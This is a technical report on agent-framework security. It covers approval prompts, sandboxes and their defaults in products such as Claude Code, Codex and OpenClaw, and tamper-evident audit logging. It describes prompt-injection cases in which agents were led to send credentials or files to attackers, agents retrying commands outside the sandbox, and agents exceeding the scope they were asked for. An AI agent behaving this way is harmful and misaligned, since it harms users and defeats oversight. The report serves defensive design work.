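*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) lists two limits on what an agent can reach in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK): an isolated runtime and OAuth scopes, which restrict what a credential permits. Neither would determine whether an individual refund is appropriate, so a shop using ADK would still need a check on each payment, either from ADK or in the shop's own code.

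### How common these checks are

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen had some form of approval while the agent was running, 16 let people configure which files, tools or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let people write policies. The survey drew on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so it may have missed undisclosed mechanisms. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the material and agreed on the categories, then one classified the rest and the other spot-checked it.

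The survey counts a system as having a mechanism even if it is off by default. For example, it counts LangChain as having approval, although Mellafe Zuvic found that developers have to add it themselves. The figure of 15 out of 21 is therefore good evidence that developers want approval, but only weak evidence that the typical agent asks for it before acting.

Part of the survey is already out of date. Wang and colleagues found no production system that automatically compared an agent's actions with the user's intentions, and took this as a sign that companies had learned to rely on people. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a check, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most paid plans.

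Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, asked whether default settings would contain an agent whose model an attacker fully controlled. They considered four attacks: misusing the agent's legitimate authority, replaying a stolen credential, obtaining extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent with more authority than it needs. They ran a real LangGraph workflow with a script in place of the model, read the code that runs tools in two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules in the July 2026 MCP specification. The defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen stopped none of the attacks. MCP partly limited replay, because each token works with only one server.

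Only the LangGraph result comes from running code, and no test included a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that does what they say is missing. They also wrote the eight requirements they scored the frameworks against, and their two tables are inconsistent about how far MCP meets three of them (key rotation, revocation and audit). But it seems well established that LangGraph lacks the check, since Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion by reading the code. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding is more a description of work left to developers than an accusation.

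Permission checks matter more when the model is cheap. In a companion test that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 18.9% of trials on average, compared with 60.3% for 12 low-cost models. A shop that handles thousands of routine complaints has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model.

### How well people answer approval requests

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't show whether people notice the dangerous ones. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more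 prompts. Auto mode's classifier, a model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own files or their employer's money may be more careful. It is harder to attribute the fall from 17% to 5% to this lack of personal stakes, which was the same early and late in a session.

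Reviewers were more alert in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task (40.3%). Participants who had first written their own policies approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. Their policies had already settled the other actions, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. But in the initial sample of 94 people, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed actions one at a time (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

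These refusal rates affect whether a maintainer should make human approval of payments mandatory. In the earlier cost comparison, the lock with an exemption prevented $400,000 of losses a year and cost $100,000. Suppose the $400,000 figure assumed that employees catch every fraudulent refund. If they catch 60%, the lock prevents $240,000 of losses and is still worthwhile. If they catch 13.6%, it prevents about $54,000, which is less than it costs. The lock breaks even when employees catch 25% of the fraud, a rate that falls between the results of the two experiments.

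Asking for approval less often may help. Suppose the shop makes 300 refunds a day, 20 of them over $100, and one of those 20 is fraudulent. If the agent asks about all 300, the employee has probably answered more than 50 requests before the fraudulent one appears, and Anthropic's figures suggest a 5% chance of catching it. If the agent asks only about the 20 large ones, the chance is closer to 17%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with two imaginary guards for a coding agent. One asks a reviewer five times and the other asks hundreds of times. The second nominally provides more oversight but may let more harm through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies for when to ask and found that their ranking changed with the assumptions about fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

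The content of the permission prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. For a refund, the employee needs to see the amount, the order's original price, the receiving account and any earlier refunds on the same order.

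Some users respond to repeated permission prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a different limitation, in which agents stayed within the permissions they had been granted but did more than they had been asked to do. Once a person has approved access to a folder, the agent can rewrite every file in it without asking again.

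An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired as people do, but it still makes mistakes. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. After improvements, it still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it. Wang and colleagues also object that an attacker who can mislead the agent's model may be able to mislead the reviewing model in the same way. For payments, a fixed limit in code is a better last barrier than a human or an automatic reviewer.

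### What a maintainer can lock

A permission check has four parts: the point where the framework intercepts a call, the rule that a refusal overrides an approval, the rules about particular actions, and the step that asks a person to decide. The case for preventing developers from removing a part differs greatly among the four.

The case for making a layer impossible to remove is strongest for the interception point, a single function that checks every tool call. Requiring it burdens developers very little, because someone who wants no restrictions can still write a check that approves everything. The function has to cover MCP calls and resumed runs, and also the built-in tools, handoffs and agents used as tools that OpenAI's tool guardrails miss. Hosted tools run on another company's servers, but the framework can at least refuse to register one until the developer has chosen whether its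 calls need approval.

Maintainers should also lock the rule that when a hook, a deny rule or an organisation's policy refuses a call, no approval from elsewhere can override it. A check that crashes, times out or needs approval when nobody is available should count as a refusal too. Some developers will object that a broken check could then stop their agent overnight. That may be a fair complaint for an order lookup, and a framework could let developers exempt tools that only read data, but a refund can wait until the check works again.

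Developers and organisations should write most of the rules, but a framework can restrict how broad an approval may be. Claude Code ignores an allow rule that consists only of a wildcard, and in auto mode it also ignores rules that approve all Python commands, because a Python command can do almost anything. These restrictions limit the damage from a careless line in a settings file and leave the developer free to approve specific actions. Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, because an attack that corrupts the call could then corrupt the rule as well. A maintainer could build in this condition too.

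Human approval is the permission check that frameworks have the least reason to make impossible to remove, because it gets in the way of tests and overnight batches. A developer who resents the approval requests can write a loop that accepts them all, which leaves a false record of human approval. It is better to require approval by default for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and to let the developer replace it with a check in code.

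The scope of an approval is a better candidate for a lock than the approval request itself. In OpenAI's SDK, an ordinary approval applies to one call, but the developer can extend it to every later call of the same tool in that run, and the extension still applies if the program saves the run and resumes it later. An employee who approved a $60 refund would then also have approved a later $6,000 one. For tools that move money, a framework could omit this option and tie each approval to the exact amount and account that the employee saw.

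## Sandboxing

Suppose the shop's developer writes a rule that lets the support agent search the delivery logs by running one script, search_logs.py, without asking for approval. The permission check compares the command with the rule and approves it. The script can open any file and contact any server that the shop's account can. If an attacker has tampered with a package that the script imports, the approved command can read the shop's payment key and send it to the attacker.

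A sandbox limits the running script and every program it starts. Even if a command looks harmless, the operating system blocks it from opening a key file or connection that the sandbox forbids. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 77 of the 290 reports involved an agent using the shell to get around a rule on another tool.

A sandbox also helps when an attacker has fooled the user. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup steps. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the user had typed the instruction. Only limits on files and network connections still work in that situation.

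Even a short list of approved destinations can leave a way out of the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, which the agent then used to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Similarly, if the shop's sandbox allows connections to the payment company, a script inside can try anything the payment company's interface offers.

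### Five kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ in how much the confined code shares with the rest of the machine. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles every program's requests for files and connections.

| Kind | How it confines code | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The framework interprets model-written code itself and refuses imports and operations that are not on a list | The developer |
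| Operating-system rules | The kernel checks what a process may read, write and connect to | Whoever controls the program that launches the command, usually the developer |
| Container | The code has its own files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel | Whoever starts the container |
| Virtual machine | The code has its own kernel inside a simulated computer | Whoever administers the host |
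| Remote sandbox | The code runs on machines that hold none of the developer's other files | The service's operator, or a developer who stops using the service |

Hugging Face's smolagents library used a restricted Python interpreter by default in 2025, and its documentation warned that no local interpreter of this kind could be completely secure. The interpreter runs in the same process as the agent, so code that bypasses its restrictions can access whatever the agent has in memory. It also doesn't restrict shell commands.

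macOS includes Seatbelt for sandboxing processes. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a command its own view of files and the network, Landlock lets a process restrict its own access, and seccomp filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. A process under Landlock can add restrictions but never remove them, so a script cannot loosen its own sandbox. The weak point is the program outside the sandbox that decides whether to apply it. Anthropic makes this criticism of Claude Code, where a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that program to run a command without the sandbox.

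In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. The agent could access only the folder the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed on the host. The drawback for companies was that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

Codex cloud runs the agent in a remote sandbox, using containers that OpenAI manages. It makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. The agent has no internet access unless the user enables it.

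This ranking assumes that every sandbox has the same access. A virtual machine that contains the payment key protects it less well than a few operating-system rules that hide the key from the agent.

### What current products do by default

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the local sandbox for GitHub's Copilot agent with three rivals in October 2026, when GitHub made it generally available. The table combines that comparison with the makers' documentation: OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, OpenClaw's *Security* and Docker's *Default security posture*.

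| Product | Sandbox by default | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Claude Code | Off | With the sandbox on, only through a filter whose list of allowed sites starts empty |
| Copilot | Off | With the sandbox on, the user can restrict it |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode | Blocked except for common package sources |
| OpenClaw | Off | Whatever the host allows |
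| Docker's agent sandboxes | Always on, as a virtual machine | Blocked until a rule allows the destination |

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read most files on the machine, including login keys and cloud credentials. It also inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. The agent's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox.

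If a command fails in the sandbox, the model may retry it outside by setting a parameter on its own tool call, which is one of the mistakes Joshi warned about. According to Anthropic, a person decides whether to allow the retry in manual mode, a classifier decides in auto mode, and nobody does in bypass mode. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry without a prompt. A developer who allows a download command because the sandbox will contain it has therefore also allowed it to run outside the sandbox. Strict sandbox mode makes Claude Code ignore the parameter, although commands on the developer's list of exclusions still run outside.

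OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, runs commands on the host without approval or a sandbox by default. Its maintainers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" because they assume that each installation serves one trusted person. That assumption is reasonable for deciding who may give the assistant orders, but it is a poor reason to leave out a sandbox, since the same documentation warns that web pages, emails and attachments can carry an attacker's instructions even when only the owner can message the assistant. The assumption is also false for the shop, where strangers write to the agent all day.

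Docker has gone furthest towards a hard requirement. Users can add network rules, but no policy setting lets the agent reach host files outside the shared folders, use the host's own Docker service, or connect directly to another sandbox. Docker can lock these limits because it controls the virtual machine, and in return it lets the agent act as administrator inside it. The shared project folder is still exposed, because the agent can change build scripts and Git hooks there that a developer may later run on the host.

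AutoGen, an agent framework from Microsoft, changed its sandboxing default after release. Starting with version 0.2.8, released in January 2024, it ran model-written code in a Docker container unless the developer chose otherwise. If Docker wasn't running, AutoGen stopped with an error that gave developers the choice of starting Docker or turning off the container with a setting or an environment variable. The change broke existing programs on machines without Docker, but their developers found out at once and could repair them with one line.

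### Fewer prompts, and some blocked work

Sandboxes reduce approval requests because a framework can let a confined command run without asking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. A model reviewed those 720 instead and rejected seven.

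People may also answer prompts better when there are fewer of them, because the testers in Anthropic's study missed more dangerous commands as a session went on. Someone who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 never reaches the stage where the testers' attention was worst. But both companies measured their own products, and neither figure shows how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 41 of the 290 reports involved a poorly fitting sandbox. Some blocked test suites, project builds or access to graphics processors. The products then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to disable it. People seldom report a sandbox that works, so the count is a poor measure of how common the problem is. The reports do show that making a poorly fitting sandbox impossible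 to remove would meet strong resistance. The shop's agent is easier to sandbox than a coding agent because its developer knows in advance that log searches need one folder and no network access.

### File systems that can undo an agent's changes

An agent can still damage any file that its sandbox lets it write to. The same study proposes a remedy, a Linux file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It works in three steps:

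1. When the agent changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate store. The agent sees the new version while the original stays as it was.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if the changes look wrong.
3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself.

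Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS pauses a command that tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user about that file. The answer applies no matter which command accesses the file, so YoloFS doesn't have to recognize every way to write a dangerous command.

The YoloFS evaluation included 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own avoided the damage in one task. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the changes for part of the job, but they had not yet reached the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex with its ordinary sandbox succeeded on 100% of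 the routine tasks and also needed 0.4 user decisions per task.

The projects in the damage test had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. A program answered the prompts in place of real users, so it is unclear whether a person would have caught the three remaining cases. For maintainers, the approach suits coding agents much better than the support agent, because a file system cannot reverse a refund and the shop can simply give its log search read-only access.

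### OpenParallax and the missing sandbox

OpenParallax is a useful test of whether a sandbox can be a hard requirement. It splits an agent into two processes. One talks to the model and can only propose tool calls, while the other, called the engine, checks the calls and runs them. The first process runs inside an operating-system sandbox that, according to OpenParallax, no configuration can disable.

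But the same documentation describes the sandbox as "best-effort". If the kernel doesn't support the sandbox, the agent starts without it and logs the gap. On Linux, the file limits need kernel version 5.13 and the network limits need version 6.7. On Windows, according to the documentation's own table, the sandbox only stops the process from starting other programs and does not limit files or the network. A healthcare researcher on Windows therefore couldn't rely on it to stop a tricked model from sending out patient records, although the documentation gives this as an example of when to trust the sandbox.

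The sandbox also surrounds the process that talks to the model but not the engine that runs tools, so it would not confine the shop's approved log script. OpenParallax's separation of the two processes is a firmer guarantee than the sandbox, because no setting merges them and the separation does not depend on the kernel's version.

A maintainer who wants a locked sandbox therefore has to decide what happens on machines where it cannot run. If the framework refuses to start, no command runs unprotected, and the failure appears during installation, when somebody is there to fix it. But nobody with an unsupported machine can use the framework, including people whose agents never run a command. Anthropic had this problem with Cowork, where any failure of the virtual machine at startup made the whole product unusable. It moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution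 inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault.

Starting the agent without a sandbox and logging a warning keeps everything running, but it relies on somebody reading the warning. Somebody might on a laptop, but on a server that moved to a new host overnight, the warning sits in a log while the agent runs unprotected. Claude Code does this by default. If its sandbox is on but cannot start, it runs commands without one, though a separate setting makes it exit instead. OpenClaw has a permissive default but is stricter in one respect: a developer who explicitly asks for the sandbox gets an error if none is available.

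Cowork's redesign suggests a better option for the shop's framework: it could start the agent without its shell tool when the sandbox is unavailable. Customers could still ask about orders and get refunds, and a log search would return an error stating what is missing. This works because only the shell tool needs the sandbox. A coding agent can do little without a shell, so starting it this way is not much different from refusing to start it.

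### The support agent on three machines

The shop's developer tests on a Windows laptop, runs the agent on a Linux server, and later moves it into a container at a hosting company. The sandbox initially fails on each machine for a different reason.

| Machine | Refuse to start | Start with a warning | Start without the shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux server | No customer service until an administrator fixes the server | Scripts can reach the payment key | Only log search waits for the fix |
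| Windows laptop | The developer cannot test anything | Scripts can read the developer's own files | The developer tests lookups and refunds |
| Container | The agent cannot run there | Scripts can reach everything in the container | Log search waits for a separate container |

The Linux server is the easy case. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolated environment it needs. Anthropic describes an exception that covers bubblewrap but not the commands inside it, which an administrator has to add only once. The framework can then let the script read the log folder while blocking its access to the network and the payment key. The maintainers should not copy Claude Code's broad read access, because a log search needs much less. They should also account for the tools outside the sandbox. Anthropic considers its shell sandbox insufficient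 on its own for agents that run fully unattended, as the shop's agent does at night.

**The Windows laptop** is harder because a small team would have to build and maintain a second kind of sandbox. Codex has two Windows sandboxes. According to UT Austin, the stronger one creates separate low-privilege accounts and needs an administrator for setup, while the weaker one restricts the user's own account. Copilot relies on MXC, an open-source layer from Microsoft that translates one policy into each operating system's mechanisms. The maintainers could use it too, but Cornelißen notes that Copilot's network protection on Windows works only if programs use the proxy settings. A hostile script would ignore them. Until the team has something better, the framework should leave the shell tool off on native Windows and direct the developer to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

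The container is the most misleading of the three because it already looks like a sandbox. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap fails because it cannot set up a private view of the system's processes. Anthropic offers a weaker mode for this case and warns that it considerably reduces security. OpenAI recommends using the container itself as the boundary and turning off Codex's inner sandbox.

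OpenAI's advice is sound for a container that holds only a coding project. The shop's container also holds the payment key, because the refund function needs it. The container protects the hosting company's machine from the script, but the script can still access the shop's key. OpenAI similarly warns that a malicious project inside such a container could steal Codex's own credentials.

The shop needs to run shell commands in a second container that has a read-only copy of the logs, no network access and no key. A framework can often detect that it is running in a container, but it cannot determine which files and variables in that container are secret. It should therefore not treat the outer container as a substitute for the sandbox unless the developer tells it to.

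### Shipping no default executor

The maintainers could avoid most of this work by shipping no executor, the component that runs the model's commands. A developer who wanted a shell tool would have to specify one, such as a Docker container, a remote service or the host itself. AutoGen did this with version 0.4 in 2025. Developers had to pass in an executor to create its code-running agent. The choices included a container and the local machine.

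This design prevents anyone from running commands on the host without choosing to. It also avoids guaranteeing protection that the framework can't provide on some machines, or committing a small team to more than it can maintain. But it protects nobody by default, whereas Android's safe network setting protected the many apps whose developers left it unchanged. Without a default, developers will copy the first example that works, and the host executor works everywhere. If the framework's tutorial uses the host, most of its users probably will too.

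The two approaches work better together. The framework should use an operating-system sandbox by default where the machine supports one, and otherwise have no executor until the developer names one. Maintainers should not try to make the sandbox impossible to remove, because the framework cannot enforce it in every environment. They can enforce a narrower rule that the framework never moves a command from the sandbox to the host on its own, even if the sandbox fails to start or the model asks for a retry. A developer who accepts the risk can still choose the host, but the choice will appear in the team's code, where a colleague can find it.

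## Logging and tracing

Logs help people work out what happened after the fact, for example when a customer complains in March that a January refund went to the wrong card. They can't stop a tool call, as permission checks and sandboxes can. In agent frameworks, "logging" refers to three kinds of record, and a record designed for one reader may be useless to another.

| | Debugging trace | Security audit record | Evidence for regulators |
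|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | The developer | Security staff and their alerting software | An auditor, a regulator or a court |
| What they want to know | Why the agent did something | Who did what, and who allowed it | Whether the company followed its rules at the time |
| What it must contain | Prompts, replies, tool inputs and outputs, timings | Time, identity, tool, decision, source of the decision, changes to settings | The audit record, the versions of the model and policy in force, and proof that nobody has altered any of it |
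| Effect of a missing entry | Usually none | An attack may go unnoticed | The company may be unable to prove its case |
| How long it is useful | Days or weeks | Months | Years |

Developers can debug well enough with traces of one run in ten, but an audit record that covers only one refund in ten is nearly worthless. Debugging traces have to include the customer's own words, which audit records can mostly leave out. In European law, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, while the Cyber Resilience Act lets users opt out of recording.

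Claude Code, which the Claude Agent SDK runs internally, shows how hard it is to design a good audit record. According to Anthropic's documentation, each permission decision can produce an event with the time, the tool, the decision and its source. The source "config" means that the decision came from settings and nobody was asked. If the shop's developer had put the refund tool in allowed_tools by mistake, "config" beside every refund would have revealed the mistake. But "config" covers rules, modes and command-line flags, so an auditor can't tell which of them approved the refund.

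Other details would mislead an auditor at the shop. If an employee approves a refund and chooses not to be asked again, SDK sessions give later refunds the same source label as the refund the employee saw. The events also identify the credential that the shop uses to call the model, so all customers look alike until the developer attaches each customer's identity, as Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* recommends. If the refund tool comes from an MCP server that the shop configured, it appears in the event only as "mcp_tool", and the setting that reveals its real name also records its arguments.

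### What OpenAI's SDK sends by default

The OpenAI Agents SDK has the most complete default trace of the five frameworks compared here. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the SDK records every run as a set of spans, which are timed steps such as a model call, a tool call, a guardrail or a handoff. Unless the developer changes a setting, the spans include the inputs and outputs of each model and function call. The SDK sends the spans in batches to OpenAI, where the developer can read them in a dashboard.

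A developer can switch tracing off in three ways:

- set the environment variable OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING to 1, which covers the whole process;
- call set_tracing_disabled(True) in the code, which also covers the whole process;
- set tracing_disabled to True in the configuration of a single run.

A fourth setting keeps the trace but omits inputs and outputs. Developers can also add a second destination for traces or replace OpenAI's with another. Of these choices, only replacing the destination keeps a full trace without sending it to OpenAI. OpenAI advises developers who want less tracing to use these controls rather than remove all observability.

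Tracing is unavailable to organisations that use OpenAI's API under a zero data retention policy, an agreement that OpenAI will not keep their data. A hospital or bank with such an agreement may need an audit record more than most organisations do, but it can't rely on the built-in dashboard for one.

Turning off tracing doesn't necessarily keep data out of OpenAI's records. In the forum thread *Sensitive data in logs*, a developer reported that disabling tracing removed their calls from the traces dashboard. They had also found two settings that keep model and tool data out of the SDK's logs, but their information still appeared on a separate logs page at OpenAI. The API probably keeps its own record of requests, which the SDK's local log settings wouldn't affect. One complaint is thin evidence, but it shows that maintainers should state which records each setting controls.

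### The other frameworks

Microsoft, Anthropic and Google use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does and sending the records to a monitoring system. The code that sends them is called an exporter. The five frameworks behave very differently by default.

| Framework | What it records | Where the record goes | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Full trace with content | OpenAI | The developer, or whoever sets the environment variables |
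| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | Steps and timings, without content | Nowhere, until the application sets up an exporter | The developer, or whoever sets the environment variables |
| Claude Agent SDK | Full transcript in plain text, but no exported events | The local disk | In TypeScript, the developer can turn the transcript off. In Python, the developer can only move it |
| LangChain | No trace | Nowhere, until someone sets a variable and a key for LangSmith, the company's monitoring service | The developer, or whoever sets the environment variables |
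| Google ADK | Ordinary log messages, without full prompts | The program's own log output | The developer, who can also export traces by naming a destination |

TaoChenOSU (2026), in *[BREAKING] Python*, proposed turning on the recording code by default in the Python version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, and the project merged the change in May. Microsoft's *Observability* still lists the setting as off, and in C# the developer has to add recording to each client or agent. The framework records prompts, replies and tool arguments only if the developer enables it. It doesn't install exporters by default either, so an application with no monitoring system still keeps no records.

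During that change, an automated reviewer noticed that content could leak. Previously, developers could turn off content recording with a helper function for Azure's monitoring service, even if an environment variable had turned it on. The first draft would have let the variable override the helper function, and prompts could have reached production logs. A maintainer needs to test every way of changing a content setting, just as they need to test every way of reaching a tool.

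The project also added an off switch, disable_instrumentation(), that other code is expected to respect. After a developer calls it, a library's attempt to turn recording back on has no effect unless the library passes an explicit "force" option. The maintainers first documented this as a promise that nothing would be recorded "no matter what", then corrected the wording because code in the same process can still force the setting or change private values. For the same reason, a framework can't promise that recording inside the process will always stay on.

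Anthropic's SDK exports nothing until the developer enables exporting and chooses an exporter, and even then it leaves out content by default. It also saves each conversation to disk so the agent can resume it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code keeps these transcripts in plain text for 30 days by default. A thief who stole the shop's server could therefore read customers' recent complaints, but the shop would have no transcript to settle a dispute six weeks after a refund. Claude Code also sends Anthropic operational metrics such as latency and usage patterns, without code or file paths, unless someone opts out.

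LangChain's *LangSmith Observability* describes a setup that requires no code changes and sends every step to LangSmith, from the customer's message to the final answer. Google's *Agent activity traces* explains how to send traces to any compatible system, but recording full prompts requires a separate setting, which the developer can apply to one run or to the whole process.

Google's sample settings are less cautious than its defaults. Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* has the developer attach messages to the exported events. The Chinese edition, *使用 OpenTelemetry 对 ADK 应用进行插桩*, also turns on message capture but recommends another setting that keeps personal data out of the spans. A developer who copies only the main block of settings would record customers' messages without thinking about it.

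### The case against mandatory logging

The strongest reason to let developers turn logging off is that traces can contain personal data. A shop's support agent, for example, may record medical details that a customer gives to explain a return. The shop must protect every copy of that data and be able to find and erase it if the customer asks. Microsoft tells developers to record content only in development or test environments. If a framework forced content into every log, a careful developer would be right to remove that requirement.

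Secrets get into logs too. A customer may paste a card number into the chat, or the agent may run a command with a password in it. When Anthropic's setting for tool details is on, logged events include the full text of shell commands, and Anthropic relies on the organisation's monitoring system to filter out anything sensitive. LangChain offers tools that mask data before logging it, which is safer because the secret never leaves the process. Masking usually looks for known patterns, though, so it can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

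The storage a log needs depends almost entirely on how much content it records. Suppose the shop's agents make 5,000 tool calls a day. Short records of 300 bytes each would take up about 550 megabytes a year. Records with 60 kilobytes of content each, the default limit on one field in Anthropic's exports, would take up about 110 gigabytes. Recording whole model requests uses even more space, because each request repeats the conversation so far. In a run of ten requests where each adds 2 kilobytes, the conversation ends at 20 kilobytes but the requests total 110 kilobytes.

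Developers also object to sending records to a vendor they didn't choose. OpenAI's SDK can run another company's model and still send traces to OpenAI, given an OpenAI key. This helps with debugging, but it is a problem for a company whose contract names who may handle customer data. Some agents also run without a network connection, for example on a ship or in a secure laboratory. A framework that can't run until it has delivered its log would be useless there.

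These are good arguments against locking content or a destination. They have much less force against a short record that stays on the machine.

### The minimal event

The maintainers of the shop's framework can separate the record from its content. For every tool call, including refused ones, the framework writes one event with five fields:

- the time;
- the identity of the agent;
- the name of the tool;
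- the decision to allow or refuse the call;
- a hash of the arguments.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. If a customer disputes a refund, the shop can take the amount and account from the payment company's records, compute the hash again and check whether it matches the one in the log. The log therefore doesn't need to contain the customer's details.

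The framework must put a call's arguments in a fixed order before hashing them, or the same refund could produce two hashes. It must also hash the version it is about to run, because a permission check can alter the arguments. In Claude Code, for instance, the parameters recorded before the permission decision can differ from those recorded after it.

An ordinary hash doesn't hide short arguments. Anthropic leaves the hash of an organisation's settings out of its events by default because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. A refund with a six-digit order number and an amount below $500 has only 50 billion possible combinations, which a single graphics card can try in under a minute. The framework should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the key away from people who only read the log.

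Content is optional and belongs in a separate store, linked to the event by its hash. The shop can then erase a customer's messages and leave the log intact. The developer or their organisation also chooses where the events go. If they don't choose, the framework should write the events to a local file, which works offline and sends nothing to a vendor. Microsoft's default, which records events but has no exporter, also avoids the privacy problem, but it leaves a shop with nothing to read after an incident.

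Logging such an event takes so little work that frameworks can make it mandatory. The single function that checks every tool call can log the event before the tool runs, so even a call that crashes the program is recorded. A second entry for the outcome would show whether the refund went through. A developer who wants no log can send events to a destination that discards them, and a colleague can see that choice in the code.

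The framework also needs a rule for when it can't write the event, such as when the disk is full. As with a broken permission check, lookups can continue, but refunds should wait. Otherwise an attacker who can fill the disk could make refunds without leaving a record. The framework should also report the gap in the log.

### Why the agent's own log is weak evidence

The process that writes the log usually has permission to change it. If the shop's agent runs shell commands under the same account and without a sandbox, one injected instruction can make it issue a refund and another can make it delete the log entry. A tampered package or a dishonest employee with access to the server can do the same. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the trustworthiness of logs after an attack among the properties at risk, and gives disabling logging as an example of how an insider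 might prepare a later attack.

Events can also disappear before they reach the file or server. Claude Code exports its log events every five seconds by default, so if something kills the process between exports, the waiting events are lost. An attacker whose last command ends the program can exploit that delay without touching a log file.

Numbering log events in order helps detect accidental losses. If event 41 directly follows event 39, an event is missing. But someone who deletes an event on purpose can renumber the rest in seconds.

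### A hash chain for the refund agent

A hash chain makes deletions harder to hide. The framework adds the previous line's hash to each log line, then hashes the whole line. The table shows four lines from the shop's agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. A common method such as SHA-256 gives 64.

| Line | Time | Agent | Tool | Decision | Arguments | Previous line's hash | This line's hash |
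|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | support-1 | lookup_order | allow | 7c1e | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 09:14:20 | support-1 | issue_refund | allow | 91b0 | a3f1 | 5d08 |
| 3 | 09:31:47 | support-1 | issue_refund | allow | e44a | 5d08 | c92b |
| 4 | 09:32:05 | support-1 | issue_refund | refuse | 03d7 | c92b | 17e6 |

Line 3 records a fraudulent refund of $5,000, and somebody deletes it. A program that checks the log recomputes every hash and compares the previous hash stored in each line with the hash of the line above. Line 4 lists the previous hash as c92b, but line 2, now directly above it, has the hash 5d08. The program reports that something is missing or altered between 09:14:20 and 09:32:05. It can't restore the missing line or determine how many lines are missing.

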